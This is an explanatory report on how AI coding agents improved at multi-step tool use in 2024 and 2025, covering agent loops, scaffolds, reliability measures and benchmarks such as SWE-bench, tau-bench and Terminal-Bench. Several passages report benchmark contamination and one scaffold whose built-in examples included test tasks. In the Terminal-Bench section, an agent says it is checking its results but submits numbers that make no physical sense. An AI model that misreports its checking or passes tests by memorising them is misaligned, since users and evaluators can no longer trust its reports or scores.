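# How much AI coding agents improved at multi-step tool use between 2024 and 2025, and what that means for engineering work

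## What a coding agent does and what there is to measure

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A language model on its own only produces text, but a tool call might run a command, open a file or change a few lines of code, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Research groups built influential early coding agents in 2024, and during 2025 the large AI companies turned the idea into products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents improved over those two years by almost any measure, but the measures count different things. Following an agent through a single task helps show why.

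### One bug fix, call by call

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a sales page that crashes whenever a customer has no orders. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles a request like this. The scaffold, the program around the model, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the developer's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call.

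Here the reply would probably be a tool call to search the project for the code behind the sales page. The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model's next call opens a file containing code that divides total sales by the number of orders. Two more calls write and run a short script that reproduces the crash. A fifth call edits the division, a sixth reruns the script without a crash, and a seventh runs the project's tests. One test fails because the new code returns nothing where the test requires a zero. The model edits the line again and the tests pass. Its next reply is a short summary with no tool call, which ends the run after nine calls.

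The example is invented, but *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in thousands of logged runs of an early agent. The agent reproduced or located the bug, then alternated between editing and running code. The runs that solved their task took a median of 12 steps.

Two features of the loop matter for measurement. Codex resends the conversation history with every query, so the prompt keeps growing. When the history gets too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, even if the bug remains. Scaffolds therefore often add other limits. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* mentions a maximum number of iterations, and Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 a task, after which the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed.

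The AI coding tools in common use before 2024 had no such loop. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "copilots" for both code completion, which proposes the next lines at the cursor, and chat, which answers questions about code. A chat tool might well have suggested the right change to the sales page, but the developer would have had to find the file, paste it in, run the tests and paste the failing one back into the chat. An agent does that work inside the loop, so an evaluation has to judge a whole chain of actions instead of one suggestion.

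### What the scaffold adds

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and in early 2024 the scaffold made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 300 bug fixes from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. When the model received some relevant files and had to write a fix in one go, it solved 2.67% of them. When it could work in a loop with a plain command line, it solved 11%, and with tools designed for language models it solved 18%. One very simple tool checked each edit for syntax errors and rejected the broken ones; without that check the score fell to 15%.

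Much of this advantage had disappeared by the end of 2025. The same research team later wrote a scaffold with a core of about a hundred lines and the command line as its only tool. According to mini-swe-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passes 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. SWE-bench Verified is a different selection of 500 issues, so the 74% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 11%, but a high score plainly no longer required elaborate tools.

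METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides similar evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared each with the same model in one of METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of them, or about half, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. The test covered only two models, both working alone. Companies design these products for use with a person watching, so the scaffold may matter more in daily work. Still, the results suggest that the period's gains came mostly from the models.

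The safest way to compare models is to hold the scaffold fixed. SWE-bench does this on one version of its leaderboard, but warns that even there, results from two successive versions of its minimal scaffold may not be comparable.

### Why many steps are hard

A run of nine calls has few chances to fail, but Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds on one request, and small error rates add up over that many. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Solving p^n = s for n gives the number of steps an agent can manage at a target success rate s, which is n = ln(s)/ln(p).

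| Success per step | Steps at about 80% success | Steps at about 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 95% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. A model whose per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point on a test of single steps, but it can complete runs ten times as long.

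The formula assumes that one error ruins the run, but real agents can recover from errors. In the sales-page example, the formula would have counted the failing test as the end of the run, but the agent fixed the problem with one more edit. Recovery was common even in the early agent that Yang and colleagues studied. The syntax check rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of its runs, and most sequences of failed edits ended in a successful one. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. Some of that drop may only reflect that hard edits are more likely to fail the first time.

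The value of p doesn't stay constant either. Sinha and colleagues gave models the very simple job of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns. Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning first did not fix this. The problem disappeared only in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, whose developers had used rewards for successful results to train them to reason before answering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports another weakness in such reasoning models. In four experiments with two of them, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. Both sets of experiments used artificial tasks, so we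 don't know how large these effects are in real software work.

Researchers also disagree about how failure builds up over longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) extended the p^n idea from steps to task length. An agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time would have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This fitted METR's data fairly well. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton showed success falling off more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

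Zhao objects that such data cannot show what happens inside a task. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success per step on half the tasks and 99.9% on the other half. At 14 steps it passes about 74% of them. Squaring that predicts 54% at 28 steps, but the true figure is 61%, because most of the runs that survive the first 14 steps are on the easier tasks. The failure rate per step appears to decline even though it is constant within each task. Zhao's objection seems right against any claim that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. p^n is still usable as a rough guide to why long tasks are hard, but it is a poor way to predict success on much longer ones.

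### Four things "improvement" can mean

The claim that coding agents improved may mean that they pass more tasks, pass longer tasks, pass the same tasks more reliably, or help people get more useful work done.

Passing more tasks is the easiest improvement to measure, because it only requires running the agent on a fixed task suite and counting the passes. The usual figure, pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent passes on a single attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run, which hides how much the score varies between runs. Counting passes also gives a ten-minute fix the same weight as a two-day project. Time horizons account for task length. They express an agent's ability as the time humans need for the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate.

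Measuring an agent's reliability requires running it on each task more than once. Two agents can both score 50% on a single run when one always passes the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on every task. Over three attempts, the first agent passes half the tasks every time and never passes the rest. The second passes, on average, 12.5% of tasks on all three attempts and 87.5% at least once. Researchers call the rate of success on all of k attempts pass^k, and the rate of success on at least one pass@k. A high pass@k may be enough for a user who can easily check results, but someone who wants to leave the agent alone needs a high pass^k.

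Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, never passes another third, and sometimes passes the rest. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores drop by a factor of two to three when an agent must pass all three attempts at a task rather than at least one.

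Whether reliability improved along with pass rates depends on how you define reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two general agent benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability. But its measure of consistent outcomes gives full marks for a task that an agent always fails and none for a task that it passes half the time, so an agent that goes from always failing a task to sometimes passing it loses points. The overall score also includes qualities such as whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. So the finding does not mean that pass^k failed to improve, and it concerns agents in general more than coding.

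Of the things there are to measure, useful work is the least closely related to benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues gave 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot programming tasks to do with Copilot and with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. With the agent, task correctness was 35% higher on average and the students spent about half as much of their own time. Existing agents did not solve these tasks alone, so they would have scored near zero on a benchmark made of them, but the students still got more done with an agent. An agent can also score well on a benchmark and slow people down, if checking its work takes longer than doing the work themselves. Later studies therefore try to measure uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done in a given time.

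The same gap between passing and being useful appears in cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines cost per success as total spending, including failed attempts and human review, divided by the number of successes. Yang and colleagues reported an average cost of $1.59 on the full SWE-bench, but that average covers only the 286 of 2,294 tasks their agent solved. Unsuccessful runs cost about $2.52 each. Including them raises the cost to roughly $19 per solved issue, not counting human review.

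### The models of 2024 and 2025

The period covers models that developers released from January 2024 to December 2025. These are the main ones for coding:

| Release | Models |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic; new version in October) |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI; full o1 in December) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) |
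| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) |
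| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |

The GPT-4 Turbo version that Yang and colleagues used dates from November 2023, so their results are the starting point for this comparison. Measurements often lag behind model releases. For example, METR did not add GPT-5.2 to its list until February 2026.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR has warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Models still don't succeed consistently when they repeat a task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested this on business workflows, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 58% of tasks on an average attempt but only 47% on every one of 20 attempts.

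## How agents got better at using tools over many steps

Pass rates show that newer agents finish more tasks, but they don't explain what changed inside the loop. The logs of failed runs offer some clues. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sampled 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released in full about a year later. These researchers, most of them at METR, assigned each failure a single cause:

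| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

An agent that repeats failed actions might keep running the same command after it returns an error. An agent that gives up too early submits a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution, often before it has looked at all the relevant code.

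### What the failure counts can support

The table shows each cause's share of failures, and o1 failed less often than GPT-4, so o1's larger share for giving up does not show that it gave up more often. For example, if GPT-4 failed 80 runs out of 100 and o1 failed 40, GPT-4 would have given up in about 21 runs and o1 in 20. Failures from repetition would have fallen from about 31 to two or three.

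The failures of o1 also came from harder tasks. An agent that stops repeating itself will pass some of the easier tasks it used to get stuck on, so those tasks no longer count among its failures. The mix of causes would then change even if the agent behaved as before on every task it still fails. A fairer comparison would use the same tasks for both models and include successful runs.

The samples are also small. The fall in repetition from 12 to 2 is probably real, because chance would produce a gap that wide only about 0.2% of the time if the runs are independent. Under the same assumption, chance would produce a gap as wide as the rise in giving up, from 8 to 16, about 7% of the time, so that rise may not be real.

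Even the fall in repetition may be partly due to a change in scaffold. METR ran GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that executes each command the model proposes. Because o1 seemed to struggle with tools, METR gave it a different scaffold, Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model propose six commands, three of which ignore its current plan, and rate them all, then runs the highest-rated one. This procedure could break some loops by itself.

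Transcripts from the simple scaffold let us compare models with the scaffold held fixed. On a small Python debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never fixed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its code in the wrong place and several of its fixes failed, but it then rewrote the whole file and got past the problem. Kwa and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a pattern that they date from GPT-4o onwards. They also found that newer models still often guessed how an interface worked and opened the manual only after an error, and that they did badly when no test showed whether their answer was right.

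### Serving a simulated customer

Benchmarks compare models more systematically than logs do, because every model attempts the same tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for a shop and an airline. The agent goes through the same kind of loop as a coding agent, though the work isn't programming. It receives a document of company rules and 13 to 15 tools, most of which read or change a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. The agent can take at most 30 actions.

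In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both amounts. This check is fast and objective, but it covers only the outcome. An agent that made the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the rules and still pass.

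GPT-4o did best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, scoring 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored 44% and 35%. The researchers examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In 55% of them, the agent gave a tool a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25%, it took the wrong kind of action, such as exchanging one item straight away when the customer wanted to exchange two and the rules allowed only one exchange call. In most of the rest, it completed only part of a longer request.

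A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. The agent can look up an account or switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to ask. A task counts as solved if the final state meets specified conditions, such as working mobile data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of these tasks, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. On tasks that required more than seven actions, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored close to zero. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding another person, which a coding agent working alone doesn't have to do. But scores also fell on longer tasks when the agent operated the phone itself.

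Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, reports that by 2026 the best models routinely scored above 80% on the shop, airline and telephone tasks. On the telephone tasks, that is more than 30 points higher than the best model's score in the 2025 test.

The older airline scores are harder to interpret. A Princeton University leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. Sierra has since repaired tasks in all three areas, so some of the rise may come from better tests. Barres and colleagues also checked a sample of conversations and found that the simulated customer's errors made success impossible in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline ones. Another Princeton page, *TAU-bench Airline*, reports that its maintainers withdrew one scaffold's results in December 2025 because the scaffold's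 built-in examples included tasks from the test.

Sierra has also added harder tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest on these, at 37%.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests a narrower skill, whether a model picks the right function and fills in its inputs correctly. Yao and colleagues point out that in early 2024 each test began with a single instruction that contained everything the model needed. A multi-turn section added later that year spreads the requests over several turns. The model receives descriptions of the available functions and passes if its calls leave a simulated system, such as a file store or a booking service, in the right state. The user's messages are fixed in advance, which avoids the errors of a simulated customer but means the test can't measure how well an agent draws out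 information that a user forgot to give.

### Passing every time

A shop that handles thousands of similar requests needs an agent that gets them right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. They run each task n times, count the successes, c, and average the estimates for all tasks. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

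pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, both attempts succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 15/28, or 54%.

An agent that passes 70% of single attempts can have almost any pass^8 up to 70%, depending on how its failures are spread:

| How the agent reaches 70% | pass^1 | pass^8 |
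|---|---|---|
| A 70% chance on every task | 70% | 6% |
| A 95% chance on half the tasks, 45% on the other half | 70% | 33% |
| Always passes 70% of tasks, never passes the rest | 70% | 70% |

The figure in the first row is 0.7^8. In the second row, nearly all of the 33% comes from the easier half of the tasks, since 0.95^8 is 66% and 0.45^8 is less than 1%. The agent in the last row is the easiest to work with because a user can learn which tasks to give it, whereas the agent in the first row might fail at any task on any day.

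GPT-4o's pass^8, the chance that it solves a task in all eight attempts, was just under 25% on the shop tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its 61% average would have given a pass^8 of only about 2%, so its failures clustered strongly on certain tasks. The drop from 61% to 25% is bad for a shop, but GPT-4o behaved much less erratically than one would expect from the average alone.

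The same arithmetic can make progress look dramatic. If an agent is equally likely to succeed at every task and improves from 70% to 90%, its pass^8 rises from 6% to 43%. Something similar may have happened on Sierra's document tasks. Between the tasks' launch and GPT-5.5's result, the best single-attempt score rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, while Sierra reports that pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. Repeated success became more common, but a higher average would produce some of that increase even without a separate gain in consistency.

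### Working in a terminal

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark released in May 2025, is closer to what coding agents do every day. The agent receives a written instruction and a command line inside an isolated computing environment. When the agent decides it has finished, the benchmark runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model whose developers tested it this way.

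The tasks include building software, repairing security holes and analysing scientific data. In one early run, GPT-4.1 had to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It opened an interactive text editor, couldn't use it properly, and gave up instead of trying another tool. In another run, an agent had to fit curves to a light spectrum and overlooked the units in the file. It said it was checking its results, but submitted numbers that made no physical sense.

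Terminal-Bench has no scores from 2024, and its tasks have changed several times since. The scores below come from its co-creators Merrill and Shaw (2025), Terminal-Bench itself, and three sites that run or collect tests: Wizwand's *Coding on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and Artificial Analysis.

| Version | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 43.2% | Merrill and Shaw |
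| 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 59.3% | Wizwand |
| 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 54.2% | Wizwand |
| 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 87.6% | Vals AI |
| 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 34.4% | Terminal-Bench |
| 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |

The gain during 2025 is probably larger than the step from 43% to 59%. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, describe version 2.0 as harder than version 1, but they also removed faults, which may have made a few tasks easier. For example, one old task required downloading a YouTube video, and a working solution could fail the next day because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

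The later score increases are harder to interpret. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* notes that version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). These repairs are very unlikely to account for the entire 28-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, since the older model would have had to fail nearly all of the repaired tasks. But the two scores alone can't rule it out, because the share of tasks repaired is slightly larger than the difference.

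Scores dropped on Terminal-Bench 3.0 because the tasks were new. Terminal-Bench compared six models on this version and the earlier one, and their scores fell from between 75% and 84% to between 14% and 34%. Version 4.0 then removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for every task. Terminal-Bench requires new runs after changes like these before anyone compares results. *TerminalWorld* (2026) objects more broadly that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' real workflows. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent handles routine work at the command line.

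### Why agents improved

The most likely single cause of the improvement is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the correct sequence of steps. This suits tool use because a model can learn from its own attempts that rereading an error message works better than running the same command again. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such training could explain why progress may have sped up from 2024. They also warn that it could be a one-time boost, if developers made the easiest improvements first.

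Some direct evidence comes from smaller open models. Wizwand's *Agent Performance on Tau-bench Telecom* lists the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters at 29% on the telephone tasks. Training it with reinforcement learning raises its score to between 42% and 45%, depending on which of four methods is used. The version with 8 billion parameters goes from 23% to between 37% and 41%, well above the larger model's score without the extra training. Training of this kind can therefore produce a large gain, but it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to other work, especially if the training tasks resembled the test. This concern extends to other benchmarks, since Merrill and Shaw built Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench 2.0, for training agents as well as testing them.

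Reasoning before acting also helps, but apparently only when the model has learned to do it. Yao and colleagues found that agents that wrote their actions as plain text did better when they wrote out their reasoning first. Giving a "think" tool to models that called functions directly made no difference, perhaps because their developers hadn't trained them to reason that way. Later reasoning models were better at this, but they weren't always good agents. METR had to change scaffolds for o1, and in tests by Barres and colleagues, the reasoning model o4-mini did worse than GPT-4.1 on the longest telephone tasks when the agent controlled the phone itself.

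The argument that longer usable context helped agents is based more on how it would help than on experiments. As the prompt grows, an agent that loses track of early material will forget instructions. Yao and colleagues saw GPT-4o drop requests that the customer made at the start of the conversation. A model that can use more of its history should make fewer such mistakes, but so should one with better training, and the benchmark scores don't separate these two effects.

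Better scaffolds are the remaining possible explanation for the improvement. They can offer clearer tools, recover from errors or, like Triframe, make the model consider alternatives. Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that the software company Warp's own agent reached 52% on version 1 of Terminal-Bench in June 2025, 9 points above the previous best. When Warp's agent and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4 each had five attempts at every task, Warp's agent solved 12 tasks that Claude Code never solved, but never solved five that Claude Code did. The scaffold may explain these differences, but so may the model or mix of models.

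### Separating the model from the scaffold

Some of the benchmark results come from a fixed scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' plain function-calling set-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 20% of the shop tasks and GPT-4o passed 61%. That is a large gain from the model alone, but both models predate most of the period. GPT-4.1 later passed 74% when Barres and colleagues tested it in a similar set-up. By then, researchers had revised the tasks and a newer model was playing the customer, so it is less certain that the additional 13 points came from the model being tested.

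On Terminal-Bench, a deliberately plain scaffold called Terminus, which gives the model only a terminal window, serves the same purpose. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in Terminus 2 according to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and Vals AI later measured GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% in the same scaffold, so better scaffolding can't explain the difference.

Running the same model in different scaffolds shows how much the scaffold contributes. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored about 5 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 gained about 3 in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in Claude Code than in Terminus on version 2.0, according to Wizwand. These small differences fit METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over its own scaffolds.

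But a poor match between model and scaffold can still lower scores a lot. Wizwand's *Agentic Task Completion on Terminal-Bench All 2* lists GPT-5.4 in seven set-ups, with scores from 47% in the open-source agent OpenCode to 77% in the best one. The model scored 63% in Terminus 2 and 72% in Codex. The 30-point range is larger than the 2025 gain in the Terminal-Bench table. So the results from fixed scaffolds support a real improvement in the models, but comparing an old model in a weak scaffold with a new one in a strong scaffold could easily overstate it.

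## Scores on real repository issues, and what a passing test proves

The best-known evidence that coding agents improved comes from SWE-bench, whose tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. On the version that AI companies quote most, the best score rose from 33% in August 2024 to about 81% at the end of 2025. The meaning of that rise depends on how the benchmark decides whether an agent has solved a task.

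### From a bug report to a grade

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report problems as "issues". To fix one, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from these pull requests. They collected about 90,000 from 12 popular projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

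One task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent receives the report and a copy of SymPy from just before the fix. After it submits its changes, the benchmark runs the tests from the human fix, which the agent never sees. The new test gives `kernS` the same expression and checks the answer. The benchmark also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to catch changes that break something else. The median task has 51 of these. An agent solves the task only if every test passes.

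The human fixes average 33 lines, but the projects average 438,000, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, had to write each fix in one go, without a loop, and solved 1.96% of the tasks. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, solved 3.8% in the same setup.

### Choosing the 500 Verified problems

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the fix, and those words are not in the report.

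OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task on how clear the report was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove the task. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI picked 500 of those, including as many as it could that would take a developer more than an hour.

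Even so, only 45 of the 500 are that long, and the reviewers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes. The software developer Simon Willison counts 231 tasks from one project, the web framework Django. A high score therefore mainly shows that an agent can make small fixes in well-known Python code.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with no change in the model. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviews mostly removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones, though an easier mix of tasks could still explain part of the increase. Scores from the two versions don't belong on the same trend line.

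### The best scores through 2025

The scores below come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, the news article *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Agent SDK*, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

| Model release | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
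| May 2024 | GPT-4o in the best of several open scaffolds | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's scaffold | 49% | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined with o1 | 65.4% | Augment Code |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Agent SDK* |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | OpenAI |

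These scores come from different test setups. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a short prompt and two general tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Augment Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the main work and o1 to choose among its attempts. The 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is higher than the 80.9% that OpenAI later gave as the best score, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Most likely, the 82% also comes from choosing among several attempts.

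Even the number of problems varied. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, notes on its SWE-bench Verified page that GPT-5's score covers only 477 of the 500 problems, because some did not run reliably on developers' systems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing problems, its score would have been 71.5%, but the actual effect of leaving them out is probably much smaller.

Models tend to score lower in a shared scaffold than at launch. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the SWE-bench team's minimal scaffold, according to a chart Willison published in February 2026. GPT-5 fell further, to roughly 65%, about ten points below its launch score. That estimate combines the 59.9% that Epoch AI cites for the smaller GPT-5-mini in this scaffold with the lead of about five points that SWE-bench (2025) reported for GPT-5 over GPT-5-mini.

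The improvement is still large when the scaffold stays the same. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used runs that Epoch AI had made in one scaffold. On 95 of the Verified problems, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63. The number of passes doubled in 15 months without extra attempts.

### What OpenAI found in the problems that models failed

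By early 2026 the best score had risen only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description does not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

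OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. If all the other problems were sound, 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

One of the flawed problems comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user pointed out that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers add to indicate what kind of value a variable holds. For the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

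The developer who fixed this put part of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. The name appears nowhere in the user's report. If an agent writes the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, the import fails before the tests in that file can run, so the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are perfect. Three reviewers had let this problem through in 2024.

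An agent can still pass such a test if it remembers the human fix. When a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions, researchers call this contamination. It is hard to avoid here because the issues, the fixes and the benchmark are all public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2.

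OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce details of some problems. GPT-5.2 wrote out the new lines of one fix after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the description and the fix for another problem from only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, but a second model checked that it had not revealed too much.

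This is good evidence that all three models were trained on at least some of the problems. We can't tell how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published neither the share of problems each model had memorized nor an estimate of the effect.

### How flawed tests and contamination distort the trend

Flawed tests make progress among high-scoring agents look smaller than it is. Suppose no agent can pass the 82 flawed problems without having memorized the fix. An agent that solves 90% of the other 418 scores 75%, and one that solves 98% of them scores 82%. The second agent fails a fifth as many of the fair problems as the first, but its score is only seven points higher.

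Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. If an agent remembers the fixes for 30 of the flawed problems, it gains six points without being any better at programming. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is also six points, so it could come from skill, memory or both.

Scores from 2026 suggest that passing flawed tests has become common. Qwen 3.8 Max ranks only 17th on Vals AI's archived Verified leaderboard, with 85.6%. An agent that solved every problem outside OpenAI's flawed group would score 83.6%, so this model must have passed at least ten of the flawed ones. It may have guessed a few correctly, but memory is a more natural explanation when a model produces a function name that appears nowhere in the description.

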